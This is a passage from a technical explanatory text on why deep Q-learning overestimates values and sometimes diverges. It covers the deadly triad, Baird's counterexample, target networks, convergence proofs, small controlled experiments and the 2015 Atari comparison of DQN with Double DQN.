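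TD learning can also diverge when the approximator is nonlinear. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a three-state process with no rewards in which the possible value estimates lie along an outward spiral, and a single parameter sets the position on it. Computing the targets moves the values slightly inward but also rotates them, and the nearest point on the spiral is then further out than the starting point. TD learning therefore diverges even though the data are on-policy. So the claim that any two members of the triad are safe holds for linear approximators but not for every nonlinear one. They called the spiral "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks could behave the same way.

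### Baird's example

Divergence can occur even when the learner has enough weights to give every state an independent value, unlike in the two-state example, where s1 and s2 share a single weight. Leemon Baird published an example of this in 1995. The version in *Off-policy methods with approximation* has seven states, two actions, no rewards and γ = 0.99. One action leads to any of the first six states with equal probability, and the other leads to the seventh. The agent chooses them with probabilities 6/7 and 1/7, so it visits all seven states equally often. It is learning about a policy that always moves to the seventh state.

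The approximator has eight weights. It estimates the value of each of the first six states as 2wᵢ + w₈, where wᵢ is used only for that state, and the value of the seventh as w₇ + 2w₈. These weights can represent any seven state values exactly, including the true ones, which are all zero.

The estimates still diverge. In the textbook's simulation, w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, so the first six states have a value of 3 and the seventh has a value of 12. The target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The first six values are each 8.88 below the target, and their errors raise the shared weight w₈. The seventh is 0.12 above the target, and its error lowers w₈, but by much less. One averaged update with a step size of 0.01 raises w₈ from 1 to about 1.076. This raises the seventh state's value to about 12.15, even though its own error would have lowered it, and all the targets rise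 with it.

Unlike updating s1 alone, this example is a complete task with a defined behaviour policy. It shows that values can diverge even when the learner has enough capacity to represent them correctly. They diverge even if the learner computes exact expected updates for all seven states at once, so sampling noise isn't the cause. Changing only the frequency of the updates to match the policy being learned restores convergence. According to the slides, similar examples exist for Q-learning.

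### What a target network changes

In the two-state example, let w⁻ be the target network's copy of the weight w. If the learner updates only s1, its target stays at 2γw⁻ until the next refresh, so w approaches 2γw⁻ and stops there. The refresh then copies this larger weight into w⁻, and the process repeats. If w converges before each refresh, it grows by a factor of 2γ per cycle, which is 1.98 at γ = 0.99.

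A target network makes w grow much more slowly. With a step size of 0.1 and a refresh every 100 updates, the first 100 updates multiply w by 1.98 instead of 11,500. But w still passes 11,500 times its starting value after 14 refreshes. At DQN's interval of 10,000 steps, that would take 140,000 steps, a small part of a 50-million-step run. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that a target network slows this divergence but does not prevent it.

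Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved convergence for a modified method with linear approximation. Their target network moves gradually towards the main one, and more slowly than the main one learns. They add two limits on length: one scales back the main network's weights before the target network uses them, and the other scales back the target network's own weights if they grow too large. They also use ridge regularization, which pulls the main network's weights towards zero at every update. If λ is the strength of this pull, the main update becomes

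w ← w + α(target − estimate) × feature − αλw.

The limits on length are enough to rule out infinite weights, but they could leave the weights stuck at the boundary. Regularization makes the repeated fits converge. In the two-state example, a full fit to s1 now gives w = 2γw⁻/(1 + λ), so the weight shrinks with each fit if λ is above 2γ − 1, which is 0.98 here.

That much regularization would badly distort other values. For example, a single state with a feature of 1 that gives a reward of 1 on every step has a true value of 100 at γ = 0.99, but with λ = 0.98 its learned value is 1/(0.01 + 0.98), or about 1.01. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence only to such a regularized solution, and only if the features are small enough relative to λ. Under those conditions, their result for Q-learning holds even if the agent's behaviour changes at every step and differs greatly from the greedy policy.

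Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on Baird's example, with constant step sizes and no limits on the length of the weight vectors. It converged over 30 runs even without regularization (λ = 0), while the standard methods diverged even with mild regularization. The number of weights probably explains why the result differs from the two-state example. Baird's eight weights can fit all seven targets exactly while the target network is fixed. Each round of fitting then sets every value to 0.99 times the old value of the seventh state, as a table would. The two-state example has only one weight, which cannot do this for both states. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a target network suffices without regularization in more general problems.

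### Q-learning that acts almost greedily

The counterexamples use training distributions chosen differently from DQN's. An ε-greedy agent mostly follows the policy it is learning about. The textbook pages in *Off-policy methods with approximation* report no known case of Q-learning diverging under such behaviour, but also no theory that explained why.

Recent proofs partly fill this gap. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, credit Meyn (2024) with the first proof that the weights of ordinary linear Q-learning eventually stay below a fixed bound, and they prove a rate at which this happens. Neither proof requires a target network, a replay buffer, regularization or limits on the weights. Earlier proofs changed the algorithm in one of these ways or made strong assumptions about the features or the agent's behaviour.

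The agent in these proofs takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows a softmax rule, which favours actions with higher estimates but gives every action some chance. The rule divides the estimates by the length of the weight vector once that length exceeds 1, so doubling all the weights beyond that point doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Liu and colleagues require ε to be small enough and the softmax sharp enough, which keeps the behaviour close to greedy.

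This result weakens the case for expecting DQN to diverge. Linear Q-learning combines all three members of the triad, yet it cannot diverge under these conditions, so a small amount of exploration does not necessarily cause divergence. But the result guarantees only that the weights reach a bounded region whose size depends on the task, and the values there may be far from correct or far above 100. Liu and colleagues prove convergence to the optimal values when the agent uses a table instead of features. Their linear result also assumes that the agent learns from each transition as it occurs, whereas DQN uses a network and replays transitions from many older policies.

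Several major reinforcement learning algorithms can diverge even while following a greedy policy, as Fairbank and Alonso showed by constructing examples in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*.

### One more parameter can reverse the growth

Van Hasselt and colleagues changed the two-state example by adding a second learnable parameter, u. The estimates become w(1 + u) for s1 and w(2 + u) for s2. Since u starts at 0, they initially match the estimates in the original example. With equal updates to both states, the values first grow as if they were diverging, then fall back and converge to the correct value of zero.

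The original values grow because the estimate for s2 is always twice the estimate for s1. Raising u reverses this growth by adding the same amount to both estimates, which brings their ratio closer to 1. For γ = 0.99 and very small steps, u rises towards 48, where the estimates are 49w and 50w. The target for s1 is then 0.99 × 50w = 49.5w, only slightly above its estimate, and updates of s2 lower w more than updates of s1 raise it, so w shrinks from then on. If w starts at 1, the value of s2 peaks at about 2,300 before it falls to zero.

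A learner's estimates can therefore far exceed any reasonable limit and still recover. Here u helps only by changing how the two estimates move together, so the example doesn't show that larger networks are safer in general.

### A first-order analysis for neural networks

The theory is much less developed for neural networks. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that there are still no global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, had a more modest aim and calculated how one small update changes all the Q-values, leaving out the target network.

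Let x stand for a state-action pair, and let ρ(x) be its share of the training data. Write T*Q(x) for the expected Q-learning target, that is, the average of r + γ max Q(s', a') over the possible next states. An averaged update changes the network's weights from θ to

θ' = θ + α Σ ρ(x) [T*Q(x) − Q(x)] ∇Q(x),

where the sum runs over all pairs and the gradient ∇Q(x) lists how fast Q(x) changes with each weight. For a small update, the value of any pair y changes by about ∇Q(y) · (θ' − θ). Substituting the first formula into the second gives

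Q'(y) ≈ Q(y) + α Σ K(y, x) ρ(x) [T*Q(x) − Q(x)], with K(y, x) = ∇Q(y) · ∇Q(x).

If Q lists the values of all the pairs, K becomes a matrix and the shares ρ(x) form a diagonal matrix D. The whole update is then

Q' ≈ Q + αKD(T*Q − Q).

Each member of the triad has its own term:

| Term | Member of the triad | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| K | Function approximation | How much an update for one pair changes the value of another |
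| D | Off-policy data | How often training uses each pair |
| T*Q | Bootstrapping | Targets that depend on the current estimates |

For a linear approximator, the formula is exact and K never changes. In the two-state example, K has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), so an update of s1 with an error of 1 raises the value of s1 by α and the value of s2 by 2α. For a table, K has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so an update changes only the entry for the updated state.

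Achiam and colleagues then asked when such an update must bring the estimates closer to the optimal values. They measured the distance by the largest error of any pair, and treated K as constant. Call this largest error E. An update for pair i reduces its own error, and bootstrapping weakens this correction by at most a factor of 1 − γ. Updates for the other pairs can disturb it, and each of their target errors can be as large as E + γE. The correction is sure to outweigh the disturbance if, for every pair i,

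(1 + γ) Σ |K(i, j)| ρ(j) ≤ (1 − γ) K(i, i) ρ(i),

where the sum runs over all other pairs j. The step size must also be small enough that αK(i, i)ρ(i) stays below 1. Under these conditions the update is a contraction: it shrinks the distance between any two sets of values by at least a fixed factor.

At γ = 0.99, the effects of updates to all other state-action pairs on a pair's value must total no more than 0.01/1.99, or about 0.5%, of the effect of the pair's own update. No practical network is likely to meet this condition, because successive screens look alike and an update for one strongly affects the next. The condition also requires some data for every pair. Achiam and colleagues call it "extremely restrictive" and accept that it may not explain why even linear TD learning usually works.

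The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On-policy learning in the two-state example violates it and still converges, because the largest error can rise for a while as long as later updates reduce it. A violation therefore doesn't predict divergence. The analysis is more useful for identifying how an update can go wrong, and Achiam and colleagues list four ways:

1. **The linear approximation breaks down.** The learning rate is so high that the formula no longer describes the update, and the values may move in directions unrelated to their targets.
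2. **The update overshoots.** The formula still holds, but the step carries values so far past their targets that the errors grow.
3. **The network generalizes too much.** Updates for some pairs change the values of others by too much, which corresponds to large entries off the diagonal of K.
4. **The network extrapolates badly.** Some pairs are rare or missing in the data, so only updates for other pairs change their values. Bootstrapping then spreads the resulting errors.

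A single run can involve several of these at once. Achiam and colleagues argue that most earlier remedies changed the data or the targets but not K. They designed the PreQN algorithm to cancel the unwanted generalization within each batch of training data.

### How a small positive error can feed itself

The last two failure modes can reinforce each other. Suppose the data contain an action x but not the action m that follows it. Neither action earns any reward, and both true values are 0. The estimates start at 0 for x and 0.1 for m. When an update raises the estimate for x, generalization raises the estimate for m by k times as much.

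The first target for x is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. As x rises towards it, m rises too, and so does the target. The value of x eventually settles where it equals its target, at

0.099/(1 − 0.99k),

provided that 0.99k is below 1:

| Generalization k | Final value of x |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 9.9 |
| 1.02 | Grows without limit |

With no generalization (k = 0), the original error passes to x almost unchanged. With k = 1, it becomes 99 times as large but remains bounded. Once k is slightly above 1, the error grows without limit, as it does in the two-state example, where k = 2. Training on transitions from m would stop this growth by pulling m's value back towards zero, but the data contain none.

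Achiam and colleagues say this feedback between missing data and excessive generalization can lead to divergence. They expect the risk to be greatest early in training, when the agent has seen the fewest actions. They also suggest that target networks, multi-step returns and Double DQN help by slowing the spread of bad values, which leaves time for errors to average out or for the agent to collect the missing data.

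Maximization bias can supply the initial error. If m were the only action available and its estimate started at −0.1, the same loop would run downward. If the next state instead offers two untried actions, with estimates of 0.1 and −0.1, their errors average to zero, but the maximum is 0.1, so the loop starts upward. Taking a maximum makes upward growth more likely, but whether the values grow without limit in this example depends on k.

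## Small simulated problems where the right values are known

In a task with a few hundred states, a computer can work out every optimal Q-value exactly. An experimenter can then compare a learner's estimates with the true values, which nobody can do for an Atari game. The experimenter can also remove one source of error, such as random rewards or missing data, and see how much error remains.

### A robot that has to reach a goal

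Thrun and Schwartz tested their 1993 predictions on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal from any starting position without hitting an obstacle. Its sensors measured the distance and direction to the goal and the obstacle. The robot chose among five actions and received a reward of 1 for entering the goal region and −1 for a collision. Each action had its own function approximator.

They tried six kinds of approximator and tuned the settings of each one separately:

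| Approximator | Result |
|---|---|
| Instance-based: stores examples and fits a local polynomial to them | Best |
| Network with sigmoidal units | Close behind |
| Network with radial basis hidden units and sigmoidal outputs | Close behind |
| Network with radial basis hidden units and linear outputs | Mediocre, and only for a narrow range of γ |
| Network with sinusoidal units | No better than random |
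| Network with radial basis units | No better than random |

The learning curves for the instance-based method cover twelve discount factors (γ) from 0.1 to 0.98. Each curve averages eight runs and shows the share of 20 separate test positions from which the robot reached the goal. Learning failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher.

Thrun and Schwartz's theory predicts this result if the approximator's errors were between about 3% and 8% of the reward for reaching the goal. With five actions, the first failure condition applies once errors reach about 3% of that reward at γ = 0.98, and about 8% at γ = 0.95. Thrun and Schwartz did not report how large the errors were.

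A high discount factor also makes learning harder for reasons unrelated to upward bias. At γ = 0.98, one step towards the goal raises the true value by only about 2%, so errors could put neighbouring states in the wrong order even if they averaged to zero after taking the maximum. Bootstrapped errors also fade more slowly, and the two-state example shows that a high γ can make a stable learner diverge. The failures at high γ are therefore consistent with overestimation but don't show that it caused them.

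Thrun and Schwartz found more direct evidence of overestimation when they inspected the learned values in the less successful cases. With linear output units, the values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. Maximization bias alone could explain this, since at γ = 0.98, new errors of up to about 0.3 in every round would accumulate to an average bias of 10. But divergence through generalization could produce the same overestimates.

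A comparison of the two networks with radial basis hidden units suggests that the growth of the values mattered. The network with sigmoidal outputs, which cannot leave a fixed range, came close to the best result, but the one with linear outputs, which can, did not. However, limiting the output would help against either fault, and the networks were tuned separately, so the comparison is loose. Isolating the effect of the maximum would have required a second learner with the same approximator and an unbiased estimate of the next state's value.

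### Roulette and a noisy grid

Van Hasselt made such a comparison in 2010, using tables instead of function approximators. A table rules out errors from generalization, so the noise came entirely from random rewards. The discount factor was 0.95 in both tasks.

The first was roulette. The player could place any of 170 bets of $1 or walk away with nothing. Almost every bet lost 5.3 cents on average, and all of them led back to the same choice. In each trial, the learner updated all 171 actions. The correct value of a typical bet is −$0.05, because the best thing to do after it is to leave. After 100,000 trials, averaged over ten experiments, Q-learning's estimates were:

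| Step size at the nth update | Estimated values of the bets |
|---|---|
| 1/n | $22.63 to $22.67 |
| 1/n^0.8 | $9.58 to $9.64 |

Double Q-learning converged much faster and did not underestimate the bets significantly.

Q-learning's remaining error came from old targets, not from too little data on the payouts. Even for a bet on a single number, the standard deviation of the payout is about $5.76, so 100,000 trials give the average to within about 2 cents. With a step size of 1/n, an estimate is the average of all its past targets, so $22.65 must equal the average payout of −$0.05 plus 0.95 times the average of all past maxima, which must have been about $23.90. Lucky wins in the first few trials pushed the maxima up, and each later target then included a maximum that was still too high. Once the payouts have averaged out, the nth update removes only about 0.05/n of the remaining error,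 so the estimates were improving very slowly by the end. The other step size gives recent targets more weight, so the early ones lose their influence sooner.

The estimated values of the bets differed by only 4 cents because every target contained the same maximum. This shared error does not change which bet looks best, but it makes every bet look better than walking away, which is worth exactly $0. The greedy policy therefore gambles forever, and its true discounted return is about −$1.05.

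*ADDQ* (2025), a paper on choosing between Q-learning and Double Q-learning state by state, considers an agent that can go left or right. If the rewards on the right are much noisier, or there are many more actions there, Q-learning can wrongly rate going right as better. In another small task, *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* found that the overestimation bias grew with the noise in the Q-values and shrank when the rewards of two competing actions were further apart, as the formulas for a single update predict.

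Van Hasselt's second task was a small grid with a start in one corner and a goal in the opposite one. Each step before the goal paid −12 or +10 with equal probability, or −1 on average. Any action at the goal paid 5 and ended the episode. The best policy needs five actions and so earns an average of 0.2 per action, and the value of the starting state is

5 × 0.95⁴ − (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) ≈ 0.36.

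The agent explored with probability 1/√n in a state it had visited n times. Van Hasselt notes that mostly greedy behaviour helps Q-learning here, because the agent tries overvalued actions more often and so gets more data to correct their values.

Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning over 10,000 steps, averaged over 10,000 experiments, but its estimate for the starting state was not much closer to the true value of 0.36. Its policies were better presumably because its errors disrupted the ranking of the actions less. A higher score under Double Q-learning therefore doesn't prove that its estimates are more accurate.

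In preliminary tests on the same grid, a higher discount factor made Q-learning perform even worse but barely affected Double Q-learning. This control, which the robot experiment lacked, shows that the maximum in Q-learning's update can make a high discount factor harmful, at least when the noise comes from random rewards.

### Curves fitted to exact values

Atari games have little of this randomness. In their Double DQN paper, van Hasselt and colleagues therefore asked whether the maximum estimated value could be too high even when the learner receives perfectly accurate data. They used a single number s as the state, and in each state they gave all ten actions the same true value. This value was sin(s) in one version and 2exp(−s²), a bell-shaped curve, in two others.

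A separate polynomial was fitted for each action to the true values at 11 of the 13 whole numbers from −6 to 6. The first action's fit left out the neighbouring states −5 and −4, the second's left out −4 and −3, and so on. The ten fitted curves therefore differed, although all ten actions had the same true values. At almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. Estimates that used one set of curves to choose the action and a second set of samples to value it were much closer to the true value on average.

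A polynomial of degree 6 has seven coefficients, too few to match 11 samples of these curves, so it was wrong even at some of the sampled states. A polynomial of degree 9 has ten coefficients and could follow the samples closely, but it overestimated the bell-shaped curve more than the degree 6 polynomial did.

The extra flexibility removed errors at the sampled states but added larger ones between them, because the samples constrain a curve only where they lie. A polynomial of degree 9 has to bend sharply to follow the steep rise and fall of the bell, and those bends can carry it far above or below the true value across a gap between samples. The gaps are in different places for different actions, so one curve may swing up where another swings down or stays close to the truth, and the maximum selects whichever curve is highest.

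Thrun and Schwartz had expected overestimation mainly when the approximator was too limited to represent the true values. The polynomials show that a flexible approximator with too little data can also overestimate. The example favours overestimation because the actions are equally good everywhere and each has its own approximator, whereas DQN's actions share most of one network. It also involves no bootstrapping, so the measured bias is that of a single maximum, before it enters any target.

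### Fitted Q-iteration, from exact to sampled

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) studied complete learning algorithms that combine bootstrapping with a neural network. They started with a version of Q-learning with perfect information, then in stages replaced its exact steps with sampled ones.

All their versions use fitted Q-iteration (FQI). In each round, the learner computes targets from its current Q-values, then holds them fixed while it trains the network to match them. DQN similarly holds its target network fixed between refreshes, but it may refresh that network before it has finished fitting the current targets.

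| Version | Training data in each round | How it computes the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-FQI | Every state-action pair, with weights that the experimenter chooses | Exact average over all possible next states |
| Sampled-FQI | A sample of transitions | Reward and next state from each sampled transition |
| Replay-FQI | A sample from a buffer of past transitions | Reward and next state from each sampled transition |

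Errors in Exact-FQI can come only from the network and from bootstrapping on its imperfect fits. Sampled-FQI adds errors from limited data. Replay-FQI is close to DQN, except that its buffer does not change during a round.

The eight tasks were small enough for a computer to calculate the optimal Q-values:

- **Four gridworlds** had random walls and measured either 16 by 16 or 64 by 64 cells. The reward rose towards the goal, and 5% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some versions described the agent's position to the network by coordinates, others by random numbers that made generalization much harder.
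- **Cliffwalk** was a chain of states in which one action moved forward and the other returned the agent to the start. Only the last state paid a reward.
- **Inverted pendulum and mountain car** were two standard control problems, which Fu and colleagues divided into discrete states.
- **Sparse graph** had 256 states with random connections, two actions in each state and a reward in one of them.

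The networks had two hidden layers of equal size, with 4 to 256 units each. The researchers divided returns and value errors by the optimal policy's return so they could average results across tasks.

### How often the values diverged

Fu and colleagues counted an experiment as divergent if the Q-values grew to more than ten times the optimal values. This happened in 0.9% of their experiments with function approximation. Divergence was also rare when they trained simulated robots with SAC, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous control, using networks of different sizes.

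This definition differs from soft divergence. If an action's true value is 2, an estimate above 20 is divergent under this definition, whereas on Atari it would have to pass 100 to count as soft divergence. Fu and colleagues' definition also excludes an estimate nine times the true value, so the 0.9% figure is a poor guide to how common ordinary overestimation was.

Many of these experiments combined all three members of the deadly triad, so the combination does not normally cause divergence. An appendix to the 2019 preprint explains this with the claim that, with a linear approximator, unbounded divergence is impossible if every state-action pair has some weight in training. That claim is not true in general, because the two-state example diverges under repeated full fits at γ = 0.99 even though both states have equal weight.

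The argument in the appendix depends on a theorem that limits the final error to δ/(1 − γ) if every fit is within δ of its targets. In the two-state example, each fit misses the targets by 0.8γw and 0.4γw. These errors grow with w, so no fixed δ bounds them in every round.

The theorem still suggests why large networks rarely diverged in Exact-FQI. If a network can match every target almost exactly, δ stays small, and the learner behaves much like a table, whose largest error shrinks by a factor of γ in each round. Sparse graph has only 512 Q-values, while a network with two layers of 256 units has 65,536 weights between those layers alone. Exact-FQI also trains the network on all 512 values, so an error in any of them adds to the training loss.

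### The best solution the network could represent

A small network may do badly because it cannot represent the optimal Q-values, or because bootstrapping leads it to a worse solution than it could represent. To separate these causes, Fu and colleagues fitted each network directly to the optimal Q-values, which gives an estimate of the best solution it can represent. They also trained each network with Exact-FQI, weighting all state-action pairs equally, and compared the largest errors of the two solutions.

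Small networks could not represent the optimal values well, and Exact-FQI often left them with a significantly larger error than direct fitting did. Large networks achieved higher returns, and bootstrapping harmed them less. This is probably because a bootstrapping network must represent every intermediate set of values in addition to the solution. If it fits one set poorly, the error carries over into the next targets.

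This comparison measures an effect of the triad short of divergence, in which the values settle on incorrect estimates. It doesn't measure upward bias, because the largest error counts equally whether an estimate is too high or too low. Fu and colleagues call the extra error a bias, but the word doesn't imply a direction here, and they say explicitly that they did not investigate overestimation.

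### Too little data and too many updates

The next experiments reintroduced sampling. To measure overfitting fairly, the researchers first recorded the sequence of Q-functions from one ordinary run, then repeated each round's fit with different amounts of data. Because all the networks in a round had the same targets, differences in their error on the full task had to come from the data.

More samples reduced this error. Data from the replay buffer also gave a lower error on the states that the current policy visits than fresh data from that policy. The buffer's data came from a different distribution from the current policy's, but they covered more of the task. Fu and colleagues concluded that a replay buffer helps mainly by reducing overfitting and widening coverage.

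More data also led to faster learning and higher final returns. Smaller networks did worse than larger ones even with few samples, because the errors from their limited capacity outweighed the benefit of less overfitting.

Too much training on the same data was also harmful. In Replay-FQI, an intermediate number of updates per sample gave the best returns. With too many, the agent sometimes learned quickly at first and then did worse. TD3, another algorithm for continuous control, also did worse with more updates per step on two simulated robots. In another test, the researchers ran each fit to the end and then went back to the intermediate network with the lowest true error or the highest return. This improved returns only modestly, even though it used knowledge of the whole task that a real learner would not have.

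Overfitting could cause maximization bias, because it produces the kind of errors between samples that led to overestimation with the polynomials. These experiments don't show whether it did, because nobody replaced the maximum or recorded whether the errors were positive.

A later study suggests that overfitting may not be the only reason extra updates do harm. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured how many independent directions the outputs of the last hidden layer effectively used, both on the same gridworlds and on Atari. The number fell during training, and fell further with more updates per step. On Atari with a fixed dataset, often only 20 to 100 of the 512 possible directions remained in use. Such a network behaves like a much smaller one and can lose the ability to fit new targets.

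The loss still occurred when the network learned the value of a fixed policy, which involves no maximum, but disappeared when the researchers replaced bootstrapped targets with observed returns. This suggests that the loss came from bootstrapping rather than maximization bias. Performance usually fell as the count fell, but this does not prove that one caused the other.

### Moving targets and changing data

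Fu and colleagues also tested separately whether moving targets and changing data cause instability, as researchers often suppose.

For the targets, they used Exact-FQI with equal weights, so the data stayed the same. They replaced each target with a mixture,

new target = α × (usual target) + (1 − α) × (current estimate).

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary FQI. A smaller α moves the targets less in each round but slows learning. If the Q-values are stored in a table and γ = 0.99, each round multiplies the largest error by at most 0.99 when α = 1, and by at most 0.999 when α = 0.1.

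In most cases α = 1 gave the fastest learning and the best final performance. Only the networks with 4 or 16 units per layer ended slightly better with lower values such as 0.1. Large jumps between rounds were therefore not a problem for the larger networks. But FQI keeps its targets fixed during each fit whatever the value of α, so the experiment does not test what happens when the targets move after every update, which is the problem that DQN's target network addresses.

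The researchers compared several ways of weighting the state-action pairs in Exact-FQI, using 256 units per layer. They measured how much these weights changed from one round to the next, and how much this raised the average squared gap between estimates and targets. Weighting pairs by the size of their current error caused the most change, followed by weighting them by how often the current policy visits them. Weights that imitated a replay buffer changed much less. The amount of change had little correlation with returns, and weighting by error performed well even though it changed the most.

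Weights that never change can still be off-policy. Equal weights, for example, can be very different from how often the greedy policy visits each state. The more relevant test for the deadly triad is therefore which weights worked best. In Exact-FQI, equal weights, replay weights and error-based weights consistently gave the highest returns for all network sizes. Weights that matched the current policy did worse, which suggests that broad coverage mattered more than on-policy data, even though on-policy data guarantees convergence for linear TD learning.

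The ranking changed when the learner worked from a replay buffer. These are some of the average returns over five random seeds, where 1 is the return of the optimal policy:

| Weighting in Replay-FQI | 16 units per layer | 64 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Equal weight for all pairs | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Visits of the current policy | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Visits of the optimal policy | 0.30 | 0.21 |
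| Size of the error | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Prioritized replay, which samples large errors more often | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Weighting transitions to match the current policy now gave about twice the return of equal weighting with the smaller network, and over 50% more with the larger one. So the finding that off-policy data do no harm does not extend from exact updates on every pair to learning in general. The researchers' own method, adversarial feature matching, chooses weights that emphasize large errors without moving too far from the buffer's average features. When it also controlled which transitions the learner sampled, it scored 0.43 and 0.51. No method came near the optimal return on average, even on these small tasks.

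In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) supplied every transition in these tasks, as in Exact-FQI, and compared the estimates with the optimal values throughout individual training runs. With weights from the current policy, the error could fall quickly at first and then settle well above zero, even when the network was able to represent the optimal values. With replay weights, the error sometimes rose sharply several times in a run. The return dropped at the same points, including after the policy had become nearly optimal.

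They explain this with a tree of seven states. The agent starts at the root and receives its reward at one of the four ends. It passes through the root in every episode but reaches any particular end less often. Errors at the ends therefore persist, and the states above them learn from wrong targets. More training on the root can't correct its value while those targets are wrong. When the states share a network, these updates can also spoil values that were already right.

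This qualifies the result on changing data. It matters a great deal which states are underrepresented in the data, though how much the data change from round to round may matter little. The problem is a form of the deadly triad, since it depends on bootstrapping, shared weights and too few corrections where they are needed. It can make training unstable even when the value estimates don't diverge without bound.

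### From small tasks to Atari

The frequencies and sizes of errors in these tasks don't carry over to Atari. In roulette, the payout of a bet on one number has a standard deviation of $5.76, and there are 171 actions to choose from. Atari has far fewer actions, and its clipped rewards vary far less, so the $22 estimate can't show how large the bias would be in DQN. The 0.9% divergence rate may be too low for Atari. Many of the experiments behind it trained on every state-action pair, while an Atari replay buffer contains only a tiny fraction of the possible screens. The network must generalize to the rest, where errors may go uncorrected for a long time.

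The results are more useful for ruling out claims about what must happen. Overestimation occurs even when values are stored in a table, so it does not require function approximation. It also occurs in curves fitted to exact values, so it does not require random rewards. Learning does not always diverge when the full deadly triad is present, and it can be unstable without the full triad. Each of these findings may or may not hold for DQN.

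None of the four original studies can separate the effects of the two faults. Every learner in the robot experiment used the biased maximum. The roulette and grid-world tests did not use function approximation, the polynomial tests did not use bootstrapping, and Fu and colleagues did not examine overestimation. Measuring the maximum's contribution in DQN requires changing how the next action's value is estimated in the target while keeping the network, games and replay buffer the same.

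## The 2015 Atari comparison of DQN and Double DQN

In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues changed how DQN values the next action and kept its network, replay buffer and settings the same. They compared this version, Double DQN, with the original on 49 Atari games and published the results in 2016. Until then, nobody knew whether overestimation was common or harmful in deep Q-learning. Atari seemed a favourable setting for Q-learning because the games are deterministic and a deep network can fit complicated value functions.

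### One changed term

The maximum in DQN's target has two functions: it picks the best-looking action and supplies that action's value. Separating them makes the change easy to see:

DQN: r + γ Q(s', argmax Q(s', a; θ⁻); θ⁻)

Double DQN: r + γ Q(s', argmax Q(s', a; θ); θ⁻)

Here "argmax" means the action a with the highest value. DQN uses the target network, θ⁻, both to pick the action and to estimate its value. Double DQN picks the action with the main network, θ, but still estimates its value with the target network.

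Suppose the target network gives "left" a value of 10 and "right" a value of 8, while the main network now gives them 8.5 and 9. With no reward and γ = 0.99, DQN's target is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. Double DQN selects "right" because the main network gives it the higher value, but uses the target network's value for it, so its target is 0.99 × 8 = 7.92. If both networks gave the same action the highest value, the two targets would be equal. For the same pair of networks, Double DQN's target is never higher than DQN's, because DQN always uses the target network's highest value.

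Double DQN separates choosing an action from valuing it less fully than Double Q-learning does. Right after each refresh, the main and target networks are identical, so DQN and Double DQN both compute ordinary Q-learning targets. Van Hasselt and colleagues accepted this because they wanted the smallest possible change to DQN, with no extra network to train. *Deep Double Q-learning* points out that DQN's targets stay fixed between refreshes, while Double DQN's can jump whenever the main network changes its preferred action.

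### How they measured overestimation

Each run lasted 50 million steps, or 200 million frames, since the agent repeats every action for four frames. That took about a week on one graphics processor. At regular intervals the researchers ran an evaluation phase of T = 125,000 steps, recorded the highest Q-value in each state the agent visited, and averaged:

(1/T) Σ max Q(Sₜ, a; θ).

(The printed formula has "argmax" in place of "max". That would average the names of the actions, so it must be a misprint.)

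"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" measures the true value by playing several more episodes after training with the best policy from the run and averaging the discounted return that followed each visited state. The plots show this average as a horizontal line. If the value estimates were unbiased, their curve would meet the line at the end of training.

The plots cover six games, with six random seeds for each algorithm. They show the median across seeds and a band that runs from the average of the two lowest values to the average of the two highest.

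### Where the estimates went

DQN overestimated values in all 49 games, by widely varying amounts. In the plotted games, its estimates consistently ended far above the returns its best policy actually earned. Double DQN's estimates ended much closer to its own best policy's returns, which were often higher than DQN's.

DQN's overestimation was most extreme in Asterix and Wizard of Wor. Its value estimates rose so high that the researchers had to plot them on a logarithmic scale, and its scores fell as the estimates rose. Double DQN was much more stable in both games.

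In Pong, DQN's value estimates were slightly too high, but van Hasselt and colleagues describe its play as optimal. One would expect this if the errors left the ranking of the actions mostly unchanged.

### Scores on 49 games

The researchers then compared scores in two tests. In the first, each episode began with up to 30 idle moves and lasted up to five minutes of game time. In the second, the agent started from one of 100 positions taken from a human expert's play and had up to 30 minutes. These varied starting positions made it harder for the agent to succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. Scores are human-normalized, so 0% matches the score from random play and 100% matches a human tester's score.

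| Test | Statistic | DQN | Double DQN | Tuned Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle starts | Median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| Idle starts | Mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
| Human starts | Median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human starts | Mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

Double DQN used the same settings as DQN, which if anything put it at a disadvantage. The tuned version of Double DQN refreshed the target network every 30,000 steps instead of 10,000, explored less, and shared one bias term across all actions in its last layer.

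These averages hide large differences between games:

| Game | DQN, idle starts | Double DQN, idle starts | DQN, human starts | Double DQN, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 233% | 617% | 136% | 654% |
| Asterix | 70% | 180% | −1% | 69% |
| Double Dunk | 17% | 397% | −350% | 600% |
| Wizard of Wor | 67% | 111% | −15% | −17% |
| Centipede | 63% | 21% | 22% | 39% |
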